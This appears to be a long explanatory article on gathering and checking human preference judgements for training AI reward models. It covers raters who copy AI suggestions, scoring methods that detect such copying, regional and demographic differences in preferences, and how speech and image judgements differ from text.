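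One group worked without help. Three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. The table compares the first group with the other three. The counts for the theme and the match score come from the plain-text group alone.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that most raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
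| GPT-4's labels that all five raters chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Excerpts given the theme "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Match between GPT-4 and the majority's labels (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's suggestions more than doubled the share of its labels that a majority accepted. They also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated without suggestions, but tied for second most common with them. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 had a smaller effect, with a majority accepting 65% of its labels.

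A quality check based on agreement would have recorded an improvement, because more raters chose the same labels. GPT-4 also appeared much more accurate when the researchers tested it against labels it had influenced. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this influence. If ChatGPT's raters consult ChatGPT, OpenAI could face a similar problem in its training data and evaluations.

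The suggestions did not save time, although participants may have spent part of the extra time answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Participants still felt more confident in their answers. The size of the effect may be different for preference data, because participants assigned themes to text instead of choosing between two responses. The researchers also gave them the suggestions, whereas someone who secretly opens a chatbot to finish sooner may copy even more of its answers. A specialist may copy fewer.

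Replacing a person with an AI can also leave a group's agreement almost unchanged. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human's labels at a time with a language model's and recalculated the group's agreement. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, agreement stayed within the margin they treated as equivalent (p = 0.004). On PolitiFact, a dataset of fact-checked claims, they could not establish equivalence (p = 0.155), though this does not show that the AI stood out. A film rater who secretly used that model would probably have passed a check on group agreement.

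### Crediting raters for what an AI does not supply

Developers can also check the pattern of raters' choices for signs of AI use. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives raters credit only for agreement with other raters that an AI's answers do not explain. The method is a form of peer prediction, which assesses people by comparing their answers when the correct answers are unknown.

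1. The developer asks an AI model to judge the comparisons, then sorts them into piles by its answer. One pile might contain every comparison in which the AI picked the blunter response, and another those in which it picked the gentler one.
2. Within each pile, the developer decides which pairs of answers count as agreement. If there are only two options, agreement usually means the same choice. On a longer scale, two answers count as agreement if raters give them to the same comparison more often than chance would predict.
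3. For each comparison that a rater judged, the developer picks a random colleague who also judged it. Agreement earns the rater a point.
4. The developer then takes a different comparison from the same pile and checks the rater's original choice against the colleague's choice there. Agreement costs the rater a point.
5. The developer averages these results within each pile, then averages the piles, giving larger piles more weight.

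If k stands for the AI's answer, a rater's expected score with two options is

score = Σ P(k) × [P(agree on the same comparison | k) − P(agree on different comparisons | k)]

where Σ means adding up the result for each value of k.

Suppose that in the pile where the AI picked the blunter response, that response is fair in 75% of comparisons, and each careful rater picks it 90% of the time in those cases. In the other 25%, it is needlessly harsh, and each careful rater picks it only 10% of the time. Two careful raters will agree on the same comparison 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Across the pile, each picks the blunter response 70% of the time, so their choices on different comparisons will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A careful rater's score in this pile is the difference, 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24.

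A rater who copies the AI picks the blunter response every time. This matches a careful colleague's choice 70% of the time, whether the two judge the same comparisons or different ones, so the copier scores 0, as does a rater who flips a coin. Two copiers agree with each other 100% of the time, which would look excellent in an ordinary agreement check, but they also score 0 because their choices match just as often on different comparisons.

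### When the score works

In this example, the rater's AI and the developer's AI give identical answers. In practice their answers may differ, and the score then depends on how much they have in common. Zhang and colleagues prove a strong guarantee and a weaker one.

The strong guarantee covers every form of cheating, up to a small error. It requires the developer's AI answers to account for nearly everything the raters' AI answers have in common with each other, and nearly everything they reveal about the correct answer. When the researchers tested five models, this requirement generally did not hold. Even separate answers from the same model usually stayed related after the researchers accounted for a third set of its answers.

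The weaker guarantee only requires careful humans to have more in common with each other than with an AI, or than two AIs have with each other, once the developer's AI answers are known:

I(X₁; X₂ | Z) > max{I(Z₁; Z₂ | Z), I(Z₁; X₂ | Z)}

X₁ and X₂ are two raters' careful judgements, Z₁ and Z₂ are the AI answers they could copy, Z is the developer's own AI answer, and I measures how much information two answers share. This condition generally held when the raters and the developer used the same AI model. It protects against people who judge some comparisons honestly and copy or guess the rest, but not against someone who forms a judgement and then blends it with the AI's answer.

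Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI responses. Two ordinary raters and two experts had judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The researchers didn't know whether any of these raters had cheated, so they treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the dataset's most common answer 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the raters.

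The table gives the average probability that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is chance. The figures in brackets are the 10th percentile across the random mixes of cheats, and show how each method did in difficult cases.

| Method | Preference comparisons | Toxicity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.60 (0.40) |
| Same score without the AI's answers | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.89 (0.83) |
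| Agreement only where raters differ from the AI | 0.70 (0.45) | 0.89 (0.82) |
| Estimating each rater's error rates | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.79) |
| Score using the AI's answers | 0.85 (0.77) | 0.91 (0.87) |

The AI's answers helped much more with preference comparisons than with toxicity labels. On preferences, each of the other methods sometimes ranked cheats above honest raters (see the bracketed figures below 0.5). The developer doesn't have to pay for an AI answer to every comparison. When copiers made up 15% of raters, the score worked better with AI answers to half the questions than with none in all but one of the tested combinations of dataset and model.

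Even so, a result of 0.85 means that the method ranks a cheat above an honest rater in about 15% of pairs. The true error rate may differ somewhat, because some of the raters assumed to be honest may already have been cheating. A low score is a good reason to check a rater's work more closely, but a poor reason on its own to dismiss them.

### When the score fails

The method is weaker if the developer guesses wrong about which AI model raters copied. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several likely models and keeping each rater's lowest score. This may be difficult in 2026, when raters can choose from many models. The researchers tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, so their results don't show how well the method would catch raters who copy a current model. If copiers are rare or each uses a different model, older methods that estimate each rater's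 error rates can work well, because the copiers' answers differ from most other raters' answers. If AI judgements become much better than human ones, raters may score higher for making mistakes that other humans share.

The method can also penalise honest people with unusual preferences, because it treats raters as interchangeable and compares each one with randomly chosen colleagues. Suppose someone from region B works mainly with people from region A and judges bluntness by a different standard. If their careful choices are unrelated to their colleagues' choices within each pile, they will score 0, the same as someone who copies an AI. If they tend to choose the opposite, their score will be negative. A company that removed the lowest scorers could then cause regional bias by losing the few people who represent region B. Comparing raters with colleagues from their own region reduces this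 risk if the region has enough raters and they have similar preferences.

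## How do preferences differ between regions?

A company has to know how much preferences differ between regions before it can tell an honest rater with unusual preferences from a careless one. Three public datasets help because they record where each rater comes from. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people around the world talked to chatbots and scored the responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger set of choices between chatbot responses that Meta collected in five countries. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) records how offensive people found social media comments. It contains no comparisons between chatbot responses, but people in every region judged the same texts.

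| | PRISM | Community Alignment | D3CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 75 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 21, in eight regions |
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 | 4,309 |
| Languages | English (99% of comparisons) | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | English |
| Task | Score up to four responses from 1 to 100 | Pick the best of four responses | Rate a comment's offensiveness on a five-point scale |
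| Who chose the prompts or comments | Raters | Raters and researchers | Researchers |
| Size | 68,371 scored responses | 233,319 comparisons | 4,554 comments, with at least 24 ratings each |

### How large are the differences?

PRISM's raters came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, describes the British and American samples as 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. In other countries, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 smaller national studies, with quotas that gave each part of the world a similar number of raters. They asked each rater to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial.

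The researchers then ranked the 21 chatbots by how often each beat the others. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. These are the largest shifts in each region, and with 21 chatbots, some will shift a long way by chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, the scores of the top ten chatbots varied so much that there was no clear order among them.

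The best regional comparison from the Meta project comes from a separate survey, for which the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers had chosen the other three to express different values. Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%.

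Carelessness is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 percentage points between the United States and India. Someone choosing at random would pick the default answer 25% of the time, so if Indians shared the American preference, about 72% of their choices would have to be random to produce the 35% figure. The survey does not show whether Americans liked the default answer for its values, its style, how well it read in English or something else.

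Zhang, Milli and colleagues found little difference in values between countries. They scored people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. In all five countries, people's scores were widely spread around the middle. However, this analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which removed 61% of American choices but only 35% of Indian ones. This may have hidden some of the difference between the countries.

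In D3CODE, raters agreed only slightly more with others from their own region than with those from other regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across regions. The ratio of within-region to cross-region agreement was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, at 1.36, and lowest in the group containing China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, at 1.00. Agreement was bound to be low because the researchers chose half the comments because they were likely to divide people.

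Some comments split the regions evenly. Raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania judged a remark about transgender athletes offensive, while those in the other four regions did not. But as few as three people could decide a region's verdict. If three raters decided each verdict, and every rater had a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, the regions would split four against four 27% of the time. A list of the most divisive comments will therefore include some that split the regions by chance.

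### A gap that disappears

PRISM's raters chose their own topics, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Topics also affected which chatbots did well. Zephyr-7B ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Raters who preferred to argue about politics could therefore make their region appear to prefer Zephyr. Kirk and colleagues warn about this problem and reduced it by comparing people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation, but the topics within each type could still differ.

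The gap between regions A and B can show how much topic choice might mislead a company. Suppose each region supplies 600 comparisons, which the company sorts by topic.

| | Region A picks blunter | Region B picks blunter |
|---|---|---|
| Technical questions | 450 of 500 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Personal questions | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All questions | 480 of 600 (80%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

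People in the two regions have the same preferences on each topic. The 40-point gap arises because people in region A ask mostly technical questions and people in region B ask mostly personal ones. If the company weighted the topics equally, people in both regions would favour the blunter answer 60% of the time.

The company would still be wrong to treat the regions as identical, because a chatbot for region B has to handle many more personal questions. But it needs a reward model that distinguishes the topics, rather than a separate one for each region. Matching also depends on how well the company can sort its prompts by topic. Kirk and colleagues used software to group PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics, and 30% fitted none of them.

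### Other causes of an apparent gap

Language is a poor substitute for region. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Location Not Found* that French is an official language in 29 countries. They asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, without naming a country. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer 50% of the time, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. An Indonesian rater who rejects such an answer may be correcting a factual error, but a developer could easily mistake the rejection for a regional preference.

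A model may also express different values in different languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models favoured secular and self-expression values in English, but some gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi. If raters in each region judge responses in their own language, they may be comparing responses that express different values from those seen by raters elsewhere.

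Translating a fixed set of responses solves that problem but can change their tone. The researchers used professional translators for the YouGov survey and left out a few prompts that made little sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American college admissions test. In India, half the participants read the survey in Hindi and half in English, according to their preference. Comparing the two halves would not isolate the effect of translation, because people who prefer English may also differ in education and income. Randomly assigning the language to bilingual raters would be a better test.

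**Age** differs sharply between national samples. In Community Alignment, 74% of the Indian raters were aged 18 to 34, compared with 42% of the Americans. Suppose that in both countries people under 35 pick the blunter answer 70% of the time and older people 50%. India would then appear to favour bluntness about six points more than the United States, even though each age group has the same preferences in both countries. The company can remove this effect by calculating each country's preference as if both had the same mix of ages. Meta also released data from a smaller set of 2,215 raters balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

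**The platform** determines who can take part. Community Alignment's raters all needed some English because the instructions were in English, so the data may not represent people who speak none. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. People also bring different tasks to different platforms. GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, but Kirk and colleagues could not tell whether the raters, their incentives or the topics caused the difference.

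Regional averages also depend on **the model being rated**. The average PRISM participant scored 14 of the 21 chatbots. After the opening turn in each conversation, participants saw responses only from the chatbot they had scored highest. Regional averages taken over whole conversations therefore mix people's standards with their earlier choices. Scores from the opening turn give a fairer comparison because the chatbots were chosen at random.

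### Adding region to the Bradley–Terry model

Matching people on one factor after another quickly leaves too little data to compare, but a regression can estimate the effects of several factors together. Kirk and colleagues used one to estimate how the chance of someone discussing each topic varied with birth region, gender, age, ethnicity, religion and type of conversation. After they accounted for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated effects were significant at the 1% level, far more than the 1% expected by chance.

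The Bradley–Terry model can include the same factors. A number added to every response's score for a region would cancel out, so region has to change the value that raters put on some feature of the responses. Let b(y) be 1 if response y is blunt and 0 if it is gentle, and let p be the probability that rater i in region g picks A over B. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(A) − r(B) + (β_g + γ_topic + δ_age + u_i) × (b(A) − b(B))

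The first two terms on the right are the ordinary scores. β_g is region g's extra liking for bluntness, γ and δ adjust for topic and the rater's age, and u_i is the rater's personal taste. Terms for language and platform can be added in the same way. In the worked example, the estimated difference between β_A and β_B is 1.79 if the company leaves out topic and 0 if the company includes it.

In a hierarchical version, the company assumes that the regional effects come from a common bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation τ, which it estimates from the data. The personal effects get a curve of their own. This stops a prolific rater's hundreds of choices from counting as hundreds of separate people. It also pulls uncertain regional estimates towards the average, by multiplying each one by roughly

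τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the estimate's standard error. Suppose a region with few raters has an estimated effect of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.4, while τ is 0.3. The multiplier is 0.36, so the estimate shrinks to 0.29. With enough raters to cut the standard error to 0.1, it would shrink only to 0.72. This protects the company from overreacting to a handful of people, but it can also hide a small region whose preferences really are unusual.

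### Differential item functioning

A regional average can also hide a disagreement about a single prompt. The company can look for such cases using differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. An exam question functions differently if students in one group do better on it than equally able students in another. For preference data, the company checks whether otherwise similar people from different regions answer an item differently.

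Take a comment that mocks a religious custom. Raters in region B may call it offensive more often simply because they are stricter about everything. The company first measures each rater's strictness by counting how many other comments they called offensive. It then compares raters with the same count. If 40% of region A's raters and 70% of equally strict raters in region B call this comment offensive, the item functions differently. A regression can use all the raters at once:

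ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × strictness + d × region

Here p is the probability of calling the comment offensive, and region is 0 for A and 1 for B. If d is clearly different from 0, strictness does not explain the gap. In the example, d is the natural logarithm of (0.7/0.3) / (0.4/0.6), or 1.25. The company can add another term to check whether the gap changes as raters become stricter.

The test needs many raters for each item. D3CODE measures each person's strictness well, because everyone rated 40 comments, but it has too few ratings of each comment per region. The YouGov survey would work better, with about 1,000 people per country judging each prompt. At that size, the standard error of a difference between two countries is about two percentage points. With 60 prompts, about three would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance, so the company should require stronger evidence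 or retest the items that seem to differ.

A positive result could come from a bad translation, an unfamiliar reference or a real difference in values, and the method does not distinguish between them. It also misses any difference that affects every item equally. If raters in region B were stricter about all comments by the same amount, matching raters on strictness would remove the difference.

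### Two measures of regional bias

A company can look for regional bias in who supplied the judgements and in how well the reward model predicts each region's choices. The first measure is the share gap:

share gap = region's share of judgements − region's share of intended users

In Community Alignment, 33% of the raters were from India, 20% from Brazil, 19% from the United States, 15% from Italy and 14% from France. If a developer wanted to serve the five countries equally, and every rater did the same amount of work, India's share of the judgements would be 13 points too high and France's 6 points too low. To match the intended users, 13% of the judgements would have to come from the other countries instead of India. Reweighting the existing judgements by country can have a similar effect.

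A reward model can predict one region's preferences better than another's even when both supply equal shares of the data. If regions A and B each supplied half the judgements, 60% of all judgements would favour the blunter answer. A reward model that didn't distinguish between the topics would always score that answer higher, matching 80% of choices in region A but only 40% in region B. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the rater preferred. The second measure, the accuracy gap, is the difference in accuracy between regions, here 40 points.

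*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of reward models in seven of PRISM's countries. It tested an existing model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and then a version trained on each country's own preferences. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| | Existing reward model | After training on the country's data |
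|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |

The existing model was little better than guessing in Mexico, and the accuracy gap between the best and worst countries was 12.4 points. Using country data cut the gap by about half, to 6.0 points, although accuracy fell in South Africa. Each test set contained only 15% of a country's participants, so a few people could have changed that country's result considerably. The comparison also leaves out Britain and the United States, which the researchers treated as the majority.

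Rater consistency also limits a reward model's accuracy. If people in one region pick the more popular response only 65% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match 65% of their choices, so a company should measure agreement in each region before attributing a low score to the model.

The same team also tested reward models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and the answers people gave in different countries. They treated each possible answer as a response and checked whether the reward model ranked the answers by their popularity in a given country. This test covers opinions on public issues, but it cannot show whether a reward model's scores reflect how people in that country prefer an email to be written or bad news to be delivered.

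### Preferences inside the model

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to use these numbers to distinguish responses that people preferred from responses they rejected. On OASST2, a multilingual collection of chatbot conversations that people wrote and rated, the probe was right 65–69% of the time in each of seven languages. Activations therefore carry some information about preferences in languages other than English, but the result provides little evidence about regional differences because Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima count as one group.

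Galatolo and Beloucif grouped PRISM conversations by the raters' location and age. Before preference training, the models' average activations for preferred and rejected responses were clearly separate. In the finished models, the separation was much smaller or absent on PRISM, but it grew on standard training datasets. The researchers take this as evidence that such models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream.

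The data don't fully support that conclusion. PRISM differs from the standard datasets in its controversial topics, short responses and scoring method as well as its raters. About 600 of its 1,500 participants also belonged to the British and American samples. The case for a regional cause would be much stronger if the separation held for American raters but disappeared for Mexican ones on the same topics. The finding is still a good reason for developers to check an AI judge against local raters before replacing them with it.

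### Countries are not uniform groups

Many researchers object to treating a country as if it had one set of preferences. Davani and colleagues note that India has many subcultures and that calling Australia "Western" overlooks its Aboriginal cultures. They also grouped raters by moral values instead of region, and one of these groups had a higher ratio of internal to external agreement (1.46) than any region did. Other groups had ratios below 1, so grouping by moral values did not always produce more uniform groups than grouping by geography.

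PRISM shows how much people disagree within one country. No chatbot had more than a 45% chance of giving the response an American liked best among those on offer. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 Americans choose a chatbot for everyone. An all-white group's choice appeared to suit the population as a whole better than a representative group's choice, but it suited non-white people worse, which a national average would not have shown.

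Age and education can matter within a country too. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared three models' survey answers with those of 63 groups, defined by country, sex, age and education. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched the Chinese population worse than any model matched any other country. After the researchers retrained a Polish model on the five groups it had represented worst, groups of older Chinese people became its worst represented. A developer who monitored only the average for China might not have noticed which groups the model represented poorly.

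Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite an analysis by Hu and Collier, which found that traits such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. Group differences can still matter, because groups can differ widely on average even when group membership explains little of the variation. If regions A and B supply equal numbers of judgements, region explains only about 17% of the variation in individual choices, despite the 40-point gap. With a 20-point gap, from 70% to 50%, it explains about 4%. Region therefore predicts one person's preferences poorly, even when the average difference is large enough to change which answer a reward model scores higher.

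Dividing raters into smaller groups shows more of this variation but leaves fewer people in each group. Dividing Community Alignment's 3,603 raters by five countries, four age bands, two genders and four levels of education would give 160 groups, with an average of 23 people in each. In a group that small, the standard error of a preference near 50% is about ten percentage points, before allowing for people who change their minds. A developer would have to recruit more people for the groups it cares about most, or use a hierarchical model, which estimates each group's preferences partly from the data of similar groups.

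## What changes when raters judge images, speech or video?

Suppose the company adds a voice mode to its chatbot. Raters in region A now listen to the two replies about the application letter instead of reading them, and they pick the blunter one 70% of the time, down from 80%. This is a response shift, because the raters now compare recordings, and their preferences about written replies may be the same as before. A monitor built for text, however, would report a judgement shift of ten percentage points. Modality, the form in which a response reaches the rater, affects which qualities people judge, how long they take and how much they normally disagree.

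### The same words, read and heard

*Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge an answer differently when they hear it. GPT-4 answered 80 requests someone might make to a voice assistant, such as how to start running. Raters read the answers or heard them in a synthetic voice, and scored six qualities from 0 to 2.

| | Read | Heard |
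|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |

Only the falls in the last three rows were statistically significant. The main complaints were that the spoken answers were too long and contained too much information. Listeners can't skim a list the way readers can. Tracking only helpfulness and correctness would have shown no difference between text and speech.

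These raters scored one answer at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether listening would reverse a choice between two answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested this with 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two chatbot responses. They randomly assigned people in the United States to read or hear the responses and score them from 1 to 100. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and about nine scored each response as text and about nine as audio. The researchers counted the response with the higher average score as the winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner in 53 of the 100 exchanges, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

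That figure probably overstates the effect of listening, because two separate groups of readers would also disagree about some winners, especially when the responses were nearly equal. Readers and listeners agreed more often when the researchers counted only clear wins. A statistical model of the individual scores provides better evidence. It fitted much better when the researchers let the effect of modality vary by prompt (p < 0.001). Listening favoured different kinds of response on different prompts, so the company can't convert speech preferences into text preferences by adding ten points.

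The winner changed in 68% of the 40 exchanges that made sense only in light of the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of the others. Everyone in the main experiment read that earlier conversation, including those who listened to the replies. Having to connect a written exchange to a spoken reply may have contributed to the difference.

Many developers create speech data by running old text responses through a synthetic voice. These results are a reason to collect judgements from listeners instead. Cho and colleagues collected such judgements for SpeechPref, a set of 20,000 comparisons in which raters had to hear both responses in full before choosing. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Japanese speech models trained partly on SpeechPref. Its researchers tested the models on separate benchmarks for written-style and spoken-style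 answers, so that a gain on one could not hide a loss on the other.

### Time, order and voice

Broukhim and colleagues also measured what is normal in each modality.

| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per comparison | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Median gap between the two scores when a rater named a winner | 34 points | 20 points |
| Reliability of one rater's scores (1 is perfect) | 0.24 | 0.31 |
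| Reliability of the average of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The differences in reliability could be due to chance, but the difference in score gaps is too large for that. If the company treated any gap below 30 points as a tie, it would keep more than half of the readers' preferences but throw out more than half of the listeners'. Average scores aren't comparable either, because readers' scores were within half a point of those from PRISM's original raters, while listeners' were about seven points higher.

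The time a rater takes is a weaker sign of carelessness for speech than for text. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could skip or replay it, so someone who let both recordings play without listening and then clicked at random would take a normal amount of time. The company would learn more from the delay between the end of the second recording and the choice, but a faster rater may just be more practised. Listeners sped up during the session and readers sped up more, while both groups' average scores stayed stable.

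Raters gave higher scores to whichever response came second, in both text and speech. The experiment presented written responses one after the other so that text could be compared fairly with speech, but most text projects can show them side by side, which is impossible with two long recordings. If a speech project always played the new model's response second, the new model would appear better than it is. Randomising the order removes this bias on average. The company must then compare raters by the response they chose, not by its position, because two raters who agree but heard the responses in opposite orders will record opposite positions.

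Longer responses scored higher in both modalities, but the effect was about 40% stronger in text. This is compatible with the complaints about length in the earlier experiment, because a listener can find a long answer tiresome and still prefer it to a thin one.

The voice can change the results too. In a follow-up on 30 of the exchanges, a more expressive voice closed about 61% of the difference in score gaps between text and speech. That result was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the number of voices they compared, and the more expressive voice also differed in speed and speaker. Still, a developer that replaces its synthetic voice halfway through a project may cause a response shift even if the text stays the same. The developer should record the voice, its version and the playback speed with every judgement.

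### Who finds a picture harmful

A rater's background can affect whether an image seems harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts and the pictures AI models generated from them. Its 637 raters were recruited in 30 groups, one for each combination of five ethnicities, three age bands and two genders. They rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought others would find it.

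The table gives the probability that a random member of the first group gave a higher score than a random member of the second, where 50% means no difference.

| | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white raters | 57% | 53% |
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Aged 18–27 and aged 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The groups differed less when the question asked raters to think about other people. If a company switched to that question partway through a project, its groups would seem to converge even though nobody had changed their mind.

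Modest average differences between groups can still change whether a picture is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, the size that many safety evaluations use. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would each probably flag 24 to 28 of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category (about 5–6%) that a panel from outside the group would pass. Monitoring one trait at a time can also miss a distinctive group. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.04 for raters aged 18 to 27, but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27.

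The researchers also compared DIVE's ratings with earlier verdicts by raters trained in safety policy. The trained raters missed many pictures that DIVE's raters considered biased. Part of this difference comes from the method, which used the higher of each person's two harm scores. The trained raters' backgrounds are also unknown, so their training may explain the rest.

Overall agreement in DIVE was low (0.24). This would be a poor baseline for ordinary pictures, because the researchers favoured pictures that had already divided the trained raters. People also judged each picture together with its prompt, so DIVE does not show how much they reacted to each.

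### Do image scores hold for newer generators?

When raters judge quality instead of harm, their agreement depends heavily on which image generators they are comparing. For *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), ten people judged each set of test pictures. They agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 1.4. A developer that retires its weak generators should therefore expect agreement to fall, even if the raters are as careful as before.

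Wu and colleagues used their data to train HPSv2, a reward model for images. Two years later, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a successor, *HPSv3*, on comparisons that included real photographs and images from newer generators. HPSv2 appears to have gone out of date, since it predicted 83.3% of human choices on its own test set but only 65.3% on the new one. HPSv3 predicted 76.9% on the new set.

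Another result in the same paper casts doubt on this. HPSv2 is a retrained version of CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with text. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the new data, it reached only 63.5% on the new test set, slightly worse than HPSv2, so newer data alone did not help. HPSv3's advantage seems to come mostly from its larger underlying model, and the new comparisons may be harder.

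*HPSv3++* (2026) ran a similar test of HPSv3, using people's comparisons of pictures from Qwen-Image, a generator missing from HPSv3's training data. HPSv3 predicted about 75% of their choices on appearance and 73% on how well a picture matched the prompt. Both figures are close to the 76.9% on its own test set, so HPSv3 seems to be nearly as accurate on the new generator's pictures.

But the researchers had first deleted every comparison in which HPSv3 and a second AI model both disagreed with the human. This removed 47,000 of 164,000 comparisons about appearance and 50,000 of 145,000 about the prompt. If the test set is typical, counting these as errors would cut HPSv3's accuracy to about 53% on appearance and 48% on the prompt, roughly the same as guessing. If the human was wrong in every deleted comparison, its accuracy would instead be about 82% on both. We can't tell from the published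 figures whether HPSv3 still works on the new generator. Developers should keep an unfiltered set of human choices to test this.

The spread of a reward model's scores may give an earlier warning, because measuring it needs no human labels. For pictures generated from the same prompt, HPSv3's scores had a standard deviation of 2.79 on Qwen-Image and 3.53 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose pictures it had seen in training. After HPSv3 was trained on Qwen-Image comparisons, these rose to 5.63 and 3.65. A narrow spread may therefore mean that the pictures are unfamiliar, but it may also mean that they look alike, which often happens during a generator's reinforcement learning. A model can also give widely spread scores that are wrong. A fall in the spread is a good reason to pay for new human judgements, but it doesn't show that accuracy has dropped.

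### When the reward model ignores the picture

Some reward models score written answers about a picture. Suppose a user uploads a photo and asks what the dog is carrying. The reward model has to use the photo to tell a right answer from a wrong one. But if raters usually preferred careful-sounding answers in the training data, the model can often predict their choices from the wording alone.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, looked for this problem in three datasets. They trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on all three, which gave three tests on familiar data and six on unfamiliar. Average accuracy was 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on unfamiliar. They then removed the pictures from the familiar tests, and accuracy fell by only 2.8 percentage points. When they also left the pictures out of training, accuracy was only 1.2 points below the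 original.

POVID's creators made the dataset's rejected answers by inserting errors into correct ones, which often added details that the question hadn't asked for. A model could learn to penalise the extra details without checking whether they were true. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's own test but as low as 47.8% on another dataset. A model could also use length to guess the preferred answer, which was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's comparisons but only 31.5% of POVID's. Length was not the whole explanation, because models that saw only text remained accurate on familiar data after the researchers balanced the lengths.

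The researchers also split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model got the comparison right. The full model, which could see the pictures, was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the comparisons the text-only model got right than on those it got wrong, so the two models were evidently relying on much the same clues.

Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the full one and gives each comparison the weight

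w = L_text / (L_text + L_full)

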